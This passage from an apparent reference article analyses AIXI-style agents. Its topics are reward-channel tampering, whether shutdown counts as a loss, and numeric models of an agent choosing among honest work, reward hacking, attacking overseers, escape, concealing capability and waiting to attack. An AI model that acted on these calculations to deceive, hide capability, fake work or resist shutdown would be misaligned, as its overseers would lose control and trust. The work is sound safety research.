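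The interviewer asked why the designers could not just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that a reinforcement learner has actions and observations, and that the program selecting its actions has no clear place to insert an English sentence that would have the effect it describes. Chatbots do respond to such sentences, but their developers train them partly by rewarding answers that people rate well, so their training also has a reward channel.

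After a while, the agent has two hypotheses about its rewards. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers are the same as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. More cycles of ordinary operation would not change the relative weight of the hypotheses, because both predict every reward equally well.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with an experiment. In an article for general readers that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent could put a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent writes 1 on the paper, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. In the installation Cohen describes, the agent receives 1, so it discards the box hypothesis and from then on tries to maximise the number its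 camera records.

The test is worthwhile if the agent expects to gain more reward from it than it loses by running it. Suppose the agent has 1,000 cycles left, expects the box to go on showing 0.6, and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 10%. If that hypothesis is right, the paper will add 0.4 per cycle, or 400 in all, so the expected gain is 40. If the agent gives up a whole cycle's reward to run the test, it loses 0.6. The test would still be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%, where the expected gain is 0.8.

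The agent is not mistaken, because the reward in that machine does depend on the camera, as the experiment shows. The designers could try to correct the agent by sending a reward of 0 whenever paper covers the lens. But the 0 must also reach the agent by some route, and a capable agent could look for the point where it enters.

### What the argument assumes

The paper goes from tampering to catastrophe by way of energy. According to Cohen and Hutter's article in The Decoder, the agent will never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 for the rest of time. More energy can always reduce the risk that something will damage the camera, whether asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around it, and none would remain for people to live on. In plain words, the main premises are these:

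1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It understands what a test would cost and what it could learn from it, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in conviction that the reward follows the box and not the camera.
4. It can run the test without risking much reward.
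5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward against all comers.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in direct competition.

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and accounts for the value of information when it plans. For a practical system, both assumptions are predictions about how capable it will become.

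The third is less secure, even for AIXI. Two programs that simulate the same room and differ only in where they read off the reward are probably of similar length, so a universal prior should not strongly favour the box. But the choice of universal machine affects these lengths, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that a prior can deter an agent from experimenting. A designer could in theory give AIXI a prior under which covering the lens leads to zero reward forever, but in practice would have to anticipate every other way of separating the camera from the box.

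Overseers have most influence over the fourth premise. In the example above, the agent had almost nothing to lose by running the test because nobody was watching. If overseers would switch the machine off for trying, the agent would risk about 600 in future reward for an expected gain of 40, and a chance of discovery above roughly 6% would deter it (if it counts a shutdown as a loss). This protection could fail by accident, though. If a reflection on the lens once made a 0.6 look like a 0.8, and the agent received 0.8, that would refute the box hypothesis without any experiment.

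The argument needs its last two premises to get from a tampered camera to a threat to human survival. The University of Oxford's public summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, makes the conclusion about energy conditional on "two assumptions". In an online discussion of the paper, one critic accepted that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards but could not see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. The premises about power are meant to supply those assumptions, but they are hard to test in advance. An advanced chess program beats any human from the normal starting position, but it can still lose if it starts without its queen. Humans would begin a contest in control of the power stations, the factories and the building that houses the machine. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how advanced an agent must be to overcome that handicap.

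The competition for energy raises the same choice between hiding and fighting that the online debaters had considered, and a high probability of winning is not enough to make fighting the better choice. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion holds only if the agent is so far ahead that taking the energy is safer than leaving it with people. The agent must also be patient, since one with the five-second discount discussed earlier would have almost no reason to build a fortress. Cohen and Hutter suggest a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans. Their technical paper discusses myopia and several other ways around the problem, along with concerns about each.

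Another objection accepts the reasoning about reward maximisers but denies that training produces them. One critic in the same online discussion imagined a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but declines them because they would change his motives. This is also Hibbard's account of why people refuse drugs. A trained system might likewise understand where its rewards come from without pursuing them. Cohen answered that an agent's deeper motives need not matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing his reasons. Similarly, if a system tries to maximise its reward, one can work out the consequences without knowing why it does so.

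The reply works only if the system tries to maximise its reward, which the critics dispute. Another critic pointed out that a person who loves video games does not want points obtained by cheating, so this player and a reward maximiser would behave differently once cheating became possible. The critic added that a highly competent reward maximiser would tamper with the score and so would not be the best at playing the game. It is therefore uncertain which kind of player developers would get if they trained for skill at games. These objections do not apply to AIXI, which pursues reward by definition.

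Hutter still relies on the argument, with some caution. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter cite the 2022 paper for the claim that AIXI would "arguably" seek power, even at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward they gave it. They use this as a reason to study a wider class of agents, whose designers could give them final goals other than reward.

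## Whether AIXI counts being switched off as a loss

A threat of shutdown restrains an agent only if the agent expects to lose something from being shut down. Ring and Orseau assumed that it would, but AIXI's expectation has to come from its universal prior.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may print a thousand observations and rewards and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can filter out all such programs in advance, because it would have to solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will ever finish. Hutter therefore leaves them in the mixture, so AIXI's probabilities for what it will receive next can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

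Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose reading the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the semimeasure loss is

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where $e$ runs over every pair of observation and reward that the environment $\nu$ could return. If $\nu$ gives one pair a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and the rest nothing, the loss is 0.1. AIXI is a rule that turns a history into an action, and it needs a new observation before it can act again. If none arrives, it never takes another action, which Martin and his co-authors consider a natural meaning of death.

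They then prove that this kind of death is equivalent to a more familiar kind, in which a special "death" observation repeats forever with a reward of 0. Assigning an environment's missing probability to this observation leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because neither an observation that never comes nor a reward of 0 adds anything to the expected total. AIXI can therefore behave as if death brings zero reward forever without containing any representation of death.

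*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a small example of the effect. In each cycle, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous one with a reward of 2. The perilous action has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the perilous one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of surviving to receive the reward also halves each cycle. The agent therefore chooses the safe action. A hacked AIXI that saw a similar risk in provoking its overseers would be careful around them for the same reason.

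### Moving the zero

If death is worth exactly 0, how bad it is depends on where 0 falls in the range of possible rewards. For example, an agent with 1,000 cycles left might receive rewards on the usual scale, from 0 to 1, or on a scale from -1 to 0 if its designers subtracted 1 from every reward.

| What happens for the next 1,000 cycles | Total on a scale from 0 to 1 | Total on a scale from −1 to 0 |
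|---|---|---|
| The agent runs with a hacked reward channel | 1,000 | 0 |
| The agent works honestly and earns 0.6 per cycle (−0.4 on the shifted scale) | 600 | −400 |
| Overseers switch the agent off at once | 0 | 0 |

On the usual scale, the hacked agent loses all its future reward when it is stopped, but on the shifted scale it loses nothing and so has no reason to resist. The honest worker would even prefer to be stopped on the shifted scale. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. It does here because the value of being switched off stays at 0 while the other values fall.

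Martin and colleagues prove a version of both results. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The proofs are for AIμ, an agent that knows its environment exactly, whereas AIXI has to estimate the risk. The second proof also requires rewards strictly below 0, so it doesn't cover a hacked agent that receives exactly 0. That agent is indifferent to being switched off, but occasional failures of its hack could make it prefer being off. If the hack failed in one cycle out of a hundred and the reward then fell to −0.4, the next 1,000 cycles would be worth −4, compared with 0 for being off.

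On the shifted scale, the agent never gains by fighting to stay on, because no plan can be worth more than 0. But while it still earns −0.4 per cycle, it has a reason to get itself stopped as soon as possible. If hacking its reward takes ten cycles, it loses 4, whereas it loses only 0.4 if it alarms its overseers so badly that they cut the power after one cycle.

Martin and his co-authors tentatively suggest using this wish as a "tripwire". A designer would make the agent suicidal, so that it destroyed itself as soon as it could, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. Other tripwires depend on a condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent might find a way around. This one needs no such condition, because the agent wants to trip it. The paper concedes that a suicidal agent is dangerous in itself, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die would be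 a significant design problem. The idea also has a commercial drawback, because the agent would be useful only while it was too weak to destroy itself.

### Survival as evidence of safety

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two descriptions of the world. Both predict the same observations, but one includes a 10% chance of death in every cycle and the other includes none. The safe description predicts survival slightly better, so with each cycle AIXI survives, the risky description loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one. After 10 cycles AIXI gives the risky description a probability of 26%, and after 50 cycles 0.5%. If the risky description is true, only about one agent in 200 survives 50 cycles, but that agent is nearly certain that it is safe.

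Martin and colleagues prove this in general. As AIXI survives, its belief in a risky environment never rises relative to its belief in an otherwise identical safe one, and its estimate of the chance of death tends to zero whatever the true chance is. They call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI only ever sees histories in which it is alive.

The theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes. In the paper's example, AIXI never jumps off a cliff, so it can go on believing forever that the jump would kill it.

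How long a threat deters AIXI therefore depends on what would trigger it. AIXI will come to discount the risk that a funder might withdraw at any time, whatever the agent does. But a rule that overseers will switch off any machine that touches its reward wiring can remain a deterrent while it is untested, like the punishment in Ring and Orseau's example. Once AIXI has touched the wiring and survived, every further cycle without a shutdown makes it more confident that none is coming. When it no longer expects a shutdown, it loses one reason to behave, but the overseers also benefit because it loses a reason to disable the switch.

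### Is the missing probability about death at all?

These results depend on reading missing probability as a chance of death, and Hutter has become less sure of that reading. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he and Cole Wyeth write that they are "not aware of strong arguments" that missing probability and the chance of death tend to coincide. Their doubt is reasonable, because the probability goes missing when some programs get stuck in a calculation, and nothing obvious connects that with a person switching the agent off.

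They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. AIXI would then make no prediction about what follows, and one cautious option is to assume the worst continuation that the rewards allow. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The death reading assumes the same thing, so AIXI using this rule behaves identically under both readings.

On other reward scales, the two readings give different results. In the perilous environment the lowest possible reward is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst still expects a reward of 1 per cycle after the interaction ends. The perilous action is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. On the scale from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so moving the zero no longer changes how much a hacked agent has to lose from the missing probability compared with the usual scale.

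A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore any program that has stopped producing output and scale up the predictions of the others so that they add to 1. An AIXI built this way always expects another observation. Wyeth and Hutter do not settle on any of the three options, and they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Whether AIXI treats its missing probability as a loss therefore depends on the designer's choice.

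### The anvil problem

An older objection is that AIXI could not connect a shutdown with the end of its rewards even if it had a good estimate of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can alter the player's mind. AIXI is a dualistic agent because it likewise assumes that its way of choosing actions is fixed and that nothing in the environment can change it.

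A real machine runs on hardware that somebody can smash or unplug. AIXI has no hypothesis in which damage to that hardware stops its own thinking, partly because its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Critics warn that it might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Similarly, AIXI could predict in detail how the cord will come out and the computer's lights will go dark, and still expect to choose its next action as usual.

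AIXI may not need a self-model if it is only a description of ideal behaviour. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, accepts that the omission is a mere detail from one perspective, but thinks that anyone studying future general intelligence needs a correct account of how a system analyses and modifies itself.

*The Problem with AIXI* argues the case as a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for the author and for Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil lands. Rob says it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. It might even expect a better view, if it had learned about its camera and thought smashing it would get the lens out of the way.

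Xia proposes adding programs that can output a special DEATH symbol, after which they output nothing. Rob replies that such a program is always longer than some program that prints the same history and then carries on as before. If the ending takes 20 extra bits to write down, AIXI gives the longer program about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and no experience so far has favoured the longer one. Xia points out that the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 does suggest 2 and then zeros forever. Rob agrees, but says that a machine's life does not look like a countdown, because every run of zeros and every punishment in its past has ended.

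The anonymous specialist who compared reward-channel hacking to drug-taking argued that the end of observations is not special, because receiving nothing is much the same as receiving the observation "black" and the worst possible reward, 0, in every cycle from then on. The second case is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight. On this view, AIXI can count being switched off as a loss without knowing that it is the computer under the desk, as long as it suspects that its rewards will be 0 after the plug is pulled.

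How strong must that suspicion be? For an agent that has already hacked its reward channel, it can be very weak. The usual reason for dropping the anvil is curiosity, because something better might lie on the other side. An agent that receives the maximum reward in every cycle has no room for anything better, so an experiment with the plug can only leave its reward unchanged or lower it. Suppose that it gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that unplugging ends its rewards. With 1,000 cycles left, the expected loss is only 0.001, but that is enough to decide the matter if leaving the plug alone is free. With a billion cycles left, the loss is 1,000, and a patient agent would go to some trouble to guard the socket. (There are also hypotheses in which leaving the plug in is what ends the rewards, but every ordinary cycle counts against some of these.)

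The anvil problem is most serious while AIXI is still exploring. Once AIXI controls its reward channel, it has much less reason to take risks with the machine it runs on, but its estimate of the danger doesn't become accurate. If it puts the chance of losing everything at one in a million, it will neglect any precaution that requires giving up more than a tiny amount of reward, unless it expects to live for a very long time.

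### What AIXI could learn about the switch

According to one of his collaborators, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He points out that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Critics answer that people also feel pain, which protects them whatever they believe. People who can't feel pain blind themselves, lose limbs to untreated sores or jump off roofs to impress their friends.

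In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests giving AIXI something like pain by lowering its reward whenever it endangers its hardware. Rob gives three replies. AIXI would learn which dangers its programmers notice, so it would not fear one they were likely to miss. It would learn to fear small, passing punishments, but might still jump off a cliff in case there was a large reward at the bottom. It would also notice that the punishments come when somebody's hand is near the button, and would test what happens when nobody is there.

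Overseers can teach such fears only before the agent captures its reward channel, because afterwards the lower reward no longer reaches it. The anonymous specialist was more hopeful about that early period, when people would control the rewards and could teach AIXI as adults teach children, by punishing dangerous experiments and sometimes by deceiving it. Unlike a teenager, AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, so it might settle into a view of the world that it never tests. The specialist thought people could in principle keep this control indefinitely, but that doing so would be very hard in practice.

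AIXI might also learn from being switched off and on again. In one thought experiment, its task is to increase the number of imaginary objects called grues, and a button in the room turns it off for a single time step. When somebody presses the button, AIXI notices only that the clock has jumped from $n$ to $n+2$. But the grues may decay, or somebody may steal them, while AIXI is off. It learns that losses tend to follow the button and tries to stop people from pressing it. It might extend the lesson to power surges or anything else that makes the clock jump, and so protect its own existence without knowing that it was doing so.

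A critic objected that AIXI only maximises a reward signal, so a gap in time means nothing to it unless the signal changes. But if the agent has hacked its reward channel, the signal probably will change, because overseers who pause the agent will probably use the pause to repair the channel. If the agent was receiving 1 per cycle before the pause, receives 0.5 after the repair, and needs 20 cycles to hack the channel again, it loses 0.5 per cycle for 20 cycles, or 10 in total, with each pause. After a few pauses, AIXI can predict this loss from ordinary experience, without a theory of its own mortality, and so has a reason to keep people away from the off switch.

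Learning this way gives AIXI a much less accurate estimate of the loss from a permanent shutdown. Every shutdown in its memory ended, so the simplest prediction is that the next one will end too and will lose it about 10 in reward. If 1,000 cycles of full reward remain, the true loss is 1,000. AIXI would resist the switch, but only about a hundredth as strongly as the true loss would justify. Unless it had other evidence, it would also treat a technician who wants to install an update the same as one who has come to scrap the machine.

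The same thought experiment suggests that AIXI would not resist some interventions. Suppose pressing the button reverses AIXI's decision rule, so that it starts destroying grues. Looking back, AIXI sees that it chose to destroy grues and that grues were then destroyed, as its model predicts. It doesn't see itself as an agent with a purpose, so nothing in its history looks odd and it has no reason to guard the button. It would not protect its memories from complete erasure either, because erasure would also remove the evidence that it is harmful. If this is right, overseers could stop a hacked AIXI more easily by changing its program than by cutting its power.

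### Universal agents that can be damaged

Some of that advantage would disappear if designers made AIXI predict its own actions as well as plan them, which several proposals try to do. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it doesn't predict that the radiation will change its actions.

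Wyeth and Hutter's remedy is a variant called "hardened AIXI". When ordinary AIXI looks back on actions it would not have chosen, it does not treat them as evidence about how the world works. Hardened AIXI ignores the record of its actions and uses its observations alone to recalculate what it would have chosen at each step. If the robot's arm did something else, the agent treats the mismatch as a fact about the world. A theorem shows that, when something interferes with its actions in a computable way, hardened AIXI does as well as an undamaged AIXI would in a world with that interference built into its rules.

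This gives AIXI a way to learn about a shutdown without going through one. Before giving the robot powerful limbs, engineers could let it study physics and tamper with its hardware in small, reversible ways. The simplest explanation of the results would be that physical events in a certain box decide whether its choices take effect. The robot could then easily predict that dropping an anvil on the box would stop them from taking effect permanently, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever. The theorem covers the interference, but the prediction about the anvil rests on an informal argument about what a good inductive reasoner would conclude. The argument also assumes that somebody has built a very close approximation to AIXI. The same training that stops the robot from destroying itself by accident would also teach it what reward it could lose by being switched off.

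Another approach lets the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. The simplest version, joint AIXI, looks for programs that explain the whole sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that its predictions can fail even in a trivial world that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. The proof uses a specially chosen, uncomputable sequence of actions, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* raises the related concern that joint AIXI's behaviour is probably too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses.

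Scaling up the predictions until they add to 1 lets a joint AIXI learn deterministic worlds reliably, but it also removes the missing probability, which Martin and his co-authors interpret as the chance of death. The agent would then have to represent a shutdown as one particular observation repeated forever, as the anonymous specialist proposed.

Wyeth prefers an agent with access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle. This lets the agent include itself among its hypotheses. It plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions as it would any other event, so it can learn that it does not act as intended in a radioactive room.

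The drawback is that the agent may not trust itself. In an example called "sink or swim", an agent that swims very well wants to cross to another island. Once in the water it could also choose to sink, and since it has never jumped in, it is not sure that it would choose to swim. It may therefore stay on the shore forever. An agent that took its future choices for granted would jump, but it could not consider that something might corrupt those choices. Wyeth published a theorem that enough self-trust makes the agent's behaviour nearly optimal, but then found an error in the proof and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

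All these agents have unlimited computing power. A working approximation would make mistakes that ideal AIXI would not, but it would make fewer with more processors. A hardened approximation might regard its earlier mistakes as interference with its actions and conclude that more computing power reduces the interference. It would then have learned to value its processors as well as its power supply. Nobody has proved that it would reason this way, because the successive approximations might not converge reliably enough to support that conclusion.

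## When a threat of shutdown or fewer resources keeps the agent in line

If an agent counts a shutdown as the loss of all its future reward, a threat to switch it off matters to the agent, but whether the threat makes it behave depends on what else it could do. The small model below compares the possibilities, using made-up numbers. It is an illustration devised for this reference.

### Work, hack or attack

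Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and being off is worth 0. Let $g$ be the discount factor (the $\gamma$ of the earlier formulas). The agent can choose among three plans:

- Honest work pays $w$ in every step, and overseers leave a working agent alone.
- Hacking the reward channel pays 1 in every step, but each step also carries a shutdown risk $h$, the probability that overseers notice and switch the agent off for good.
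- An attack on the overseers succeeds with probability $p$. Success pays 1 in every step forever, and failure means an immediate shutdown.

Honest work is worth $w + gw + g^2w + \dots = w/(1-g)$. A hacked agent collects its second reward only if it survives the first step, and its third only if it survives two, so hacking is worth $1 + g(1-h) + g^2(1-h)^2 + \dots = 1/(1-g(1-h))$. An attack is worth $p/(1-g)$. Multiplying all three by $(1-g)$ puts them on a scale where 0 means off and 1 means full reward forever:

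$$\text{work} = w, \qquad \text{hack} = T = \frac{1-g}{1-g(1-h)}, \qquad \text{attack} = p.$$

With $g = 0.99$, $T$ is 0.91 if the shutdown risk is 0.001 per step and 0.09 if it is 0.1. The table shows what the agent does in each case if honest work gives a reward of 0.6.

| Shutdown risk $h$ | Chance $p$ that an attack succeeds | Work | Hack | Attack | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.30 | Hack quietly |
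| 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.70 | Hack quietly |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.30 | Work |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.70 | Attack |

When overseers are lax, the agent hacks its reward and leaves them alone, because attacking would be the better plan only if it succeeded more than 91% of the time. The threat from strict overseers deters hacking in both of the last two rows, but the agent obeys only while $w$ exceeds $p$. Strictness makes things worse with the stronger agent, which attacks when it would otherwise have hacked quietly.

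A patient agent is easier to deter from hacking because it has more future reward to lose. For an agent with a time scale of $N = 1/(1-g)$ steps, the formula for hacking becomes $T = 1/(1+(N-1)h)$. With a time scale of 100 steps, honest work at 0.6 beats hacking once the risk exceeds about 0.7% per step. With 1,000 steps, 0.07% is enough. With the Azathoth Equation's five-second discount and one-second steps, overseers would need a 17% chance of catching the agent in every step.

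### Threatening an agent that behaves

The model assumes that overseers never shut down an agent that works honestly. In practice, they might do so by mistake, to save money, or because they have built something better. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyzes what happens when an agent that cooperates still risks being shut down.

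In that analysis, humans switch off a cooperating agent with a fixed probability in each step. An agent that confronts them loses some reward once and then runs forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 steps of reward, and confrontation is worth 99 before subtracting the one-time loss. The agent would therefore give up as much as 48.75 steps of reward to get rid of the off switch. If the agent loses nothing beyond the step that confrontation takes, a 1% risk is enough to make any agent with a discount factor above about 0.91 confront humans.

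The result depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that confrontation always succeeds. An attack that worked half the time would be worth 49.5 steps of reward, slightly less than cooperation, even if attacking carried no penalty.

A threat is dangerous if it doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. If honest work also carried a 1% risk in the model above, it would be worth only 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. A 31% chance of success would then be enough for the agent to attack, whereas before it needed more than 60%. To restrain an agent with a threat, overseers have to treat the agent better when it works than when it hacks, and the agent has to expect this. Routinely replacing old machines with new ones undermines this difference, because it ends the rewards of well-behaved agents too.

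### Waiting until an attack would succeed

So far, the chance of a successful attack has stayed fixed, but an attack that would fail today might succeed later if the agent learns more about its overseers or gains access to more machines. Saklakov's agent has no reason to wait, because an attack is certain to succeed and the agent loses the same amount whenever it attacks. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting helped.

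Suppose that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 now and 0.9 after 50 steps. An agent that works for $n$ steps and then attacks with a chance of success $p'$ can expect

$$w + g^n(p'-w).$$

With $g = 0.99$ and $w = 0.6$, this comes to 0.6 + 0.605 × 0.3 = 0.78. Working forever is worth 0.6 and attacking at once is worth 0.3, so the agent waits. The second term is positive whenever $p'$ exceeds $w$, however distant the attack is, so an agent that expects its chance of success to eventually exceed $w$ prefers attacking later to obeying forever. Until it attacks, it works exactly as an obedient agent would.

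The patient agent may wait even when attacking now would be better than never attacking. If the chance of success were 0.7 today and 0.9 in 50 steps, it would wait, because waiting would be worth 0.78. With $g = 0.9$, waiting would be worth barely more than 0.6, so the agent would attack today. A more patient agent gives overseers a longer period of good behaviour, followed by an attack that is more likely to succeed.

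Overseers can make the same calculation. If they expect $p$ to pass $w$, they have a reason to stop the agent first. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats this as a commitment problem, an idea from the theory of war. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has the strength to change them. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans halt the transition to a more capable AI if the later agreement would give them less than the present one. Halting can leave both sides worse off than a binding promise would have. AIXI would find it especially hard to make a binding promise because it recalculates the best action in every cycle. An earlier promise affects its choice only if breaking the promise would lose it reward.

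The agent also has a reason to hide its growing strength. Mohseni considers humans who would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable, in a world where such AIs are not too common. Every highly capable AI hides its capability if what it gives up to do so is worth less than $(1-\eta)V$, where $V$ is the expected value of continuing to run and $\eta$ is the chance that an evaluation exposes the concealment. For example, if continuing is worth 0.78 and evaluations expose half of all concealment, the AI will give up as much as 0.39 to hide. Well-intentioned AIs that value continuing to run also hide, so overseers who uncover concealment can't conclude that the AI is hostile.

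### Escape and patience

The agent might also run away, as some of the online debaters expected. Suppose an escape succeeds with probability 0.8, and afterwards there is a 0.0001 risk per step that somebody will find the agent and switch it off. Escape is then worth $0.8 \times T$, where $T$ is calculated with this smaller risk.

At $g = 0.99$, escape is worth 0.79, which is better than an attack with a 70% chance of success or honest work at 0.6. At $g = 0.9999$, with everything else unchanged, escape is worth only 0.40, so the agent attacks. A risk of one in 10,000 per step hardly matters to an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, but it halves the value of the future for one that looks 10,000 steps ahead. With these numbers, the agent switches from escape to attack at a time scale of about 1,430 steps.

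The same patience that makes an agent easy to deter from hacking thus makes it less willing to tolerate a surviving opponent. This conclusion assumes that victory removes all danger. If a risk of 0.0001 per step remained after a successful attack, for example because the machine needed people to repair it, the attack would be worth only 0.35 to the patient agent. It would keep working instead, which is worth 0.6. Its need for repairs gives the people who maintain it some protection, which they would lose if it could maintain itself.

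### What shutdown, limits and funding each change

The overseers' three levers act on different parts of the model.

| Lever | What it changes | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Raises the risk $h$ of hacking | Makes hacking worse than honest work | Does nothing by itself to make an attack less likely to succeed |
| Resource limits | Lower the chance $p$ of a successful attack | Make attacking worse than honest work | May also lower what honest work pays |
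| Funding | Ties $h$ to visible usefulness | Gives a hacked agent a reason to produce something | Rewards minimal or faked work |

More frequent inspections soon stop helping. Once a hacking agent faces a 10% risk of being caught at each step, raising that risk to 50% lowers the value of a hack from 0.09 to 0.02, but the agent had already rejected hacking at 10%. The increase also won't stop an agent that is about to attack.

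Limits on computing, network access or robot limbs can prevent the attack. If they lower its chance of success, $p$, from 0.7 to 0.3, the agent in the last row of the table does better by working honestly. But an agent with less equipment may also do its job less well. If its reward for honest work fell from 0.6 to 0.25, it would attack even at $p = 0.3$. Overseers could compensate by raising the reward for honest work, $w$, since reward is only a number. At $w = 0.95$, honest work would beat both a hack worth 0.91 and an attack with a 90% chance of success. They can't raise the reward without limit, though, because an agent that receives nearly full reward whatever it does has little reason to do the task well.

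Funding lets the agent combine hacking with useful work. After a hack, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every step, so it can work without losing any reward. Suppose that a hacked agent faces a 10% risk of closure per step if it is idle, but only 0.1% if it produces acceptable work. Hacking and then working is worth 0.91, compared with 0.6 for honest work. The agent does only enough work to keep the risk at 0.1%, since better work would gain it nothing. If a fabricated result reassures the funder as well as a real one, the agent has no reason to prefer the real one. Fabrication matters more for research that takes years to assess than for a task like chess, where the funder can check the result.

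A funder's threat also depends on the funder having no competitors. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without an agreement. One electricity company among many can't restrain an AI by threatening to cut it off. A coalition that controls the whole supply might, but its members could use that power for themselves and leave everyone else unprotected.

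Mohseni's model also shows how people's sources of leverage might add up. It considers an AI that cares nothing for people. Such an AI would accept a bargain that left people better off than before AI existed only if the share of resources they need is smaller than the fraction of output the AI would lose without human help plus the fraction people could make it lose if bargaining failed. If people need 20%, such a bargain is possible when the two fractions are 15% and 10%, but not when they are 5% and 2%. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that both fractions fall as AI becomes more capable.

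### Why full reward may not be enough

An agent that controls its own reward can already give itself the maximum, so more resources can only help it keep that reward for longer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that this is reason enough for AIXI to take over the world and neutralise every intelligent threat, including people, if it can.

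The model gives an idea of how strong the motive is. At $g = 0.99$, cutting the shutdown risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the value of the agent's future from 0.91 to 0.99. A further tenfold reduction adds less than 0.01. The agent would accept a one-off 8% chance of being shut down to get the first reduction, but less than a 1% chance to get the second. An agent with $g = 0.9999$ would accept a 45% chance to get the second reduction, because it nearly doubles the value of its future.

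A cap on reward therefore makes a moderately patient agent cautious once it is fairly safe, but the agent will still take more resources if it can do so without risk and they reduce the danger even slightly. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get what it wants without touching anything they have. But an AI could also harm people without a fight, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

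Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, propose another reason for an agent to want control, which would apply even where control brings no extra reward. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and later states, or how much one could learn about the actions by seeing their results. A robot that can leave a room through any of four doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment, and it has none if the doors are locked.

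Hayashi and Takahashi base their argument on Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Their version includes a term for the gap between the agent's predicted behaviour and the best possible behaviour. The same term appears in a formula for estimating empowerment, the agent's control over its environment, so the estimate rises as the agent learns and the gap closes. They conclude that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. If two regions offered the same short-term reward, such an agent would prefer the one where it had more control.

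This conclusion goes further than the algebra supports. The formula contains both the gap and the mutual information. Closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment more accurate wherever the agent is, but it does not send the agent to places where its actions have more influence. AIXI's decision rule contains no bonus for keeping options open, so AIXI is indifferent between two plans with the same total reward. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual and report no experiments. An agent with an added empowerment bonus would have a reason to gather power even after its rewards were completely safe.

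### Obedience through fear of hell

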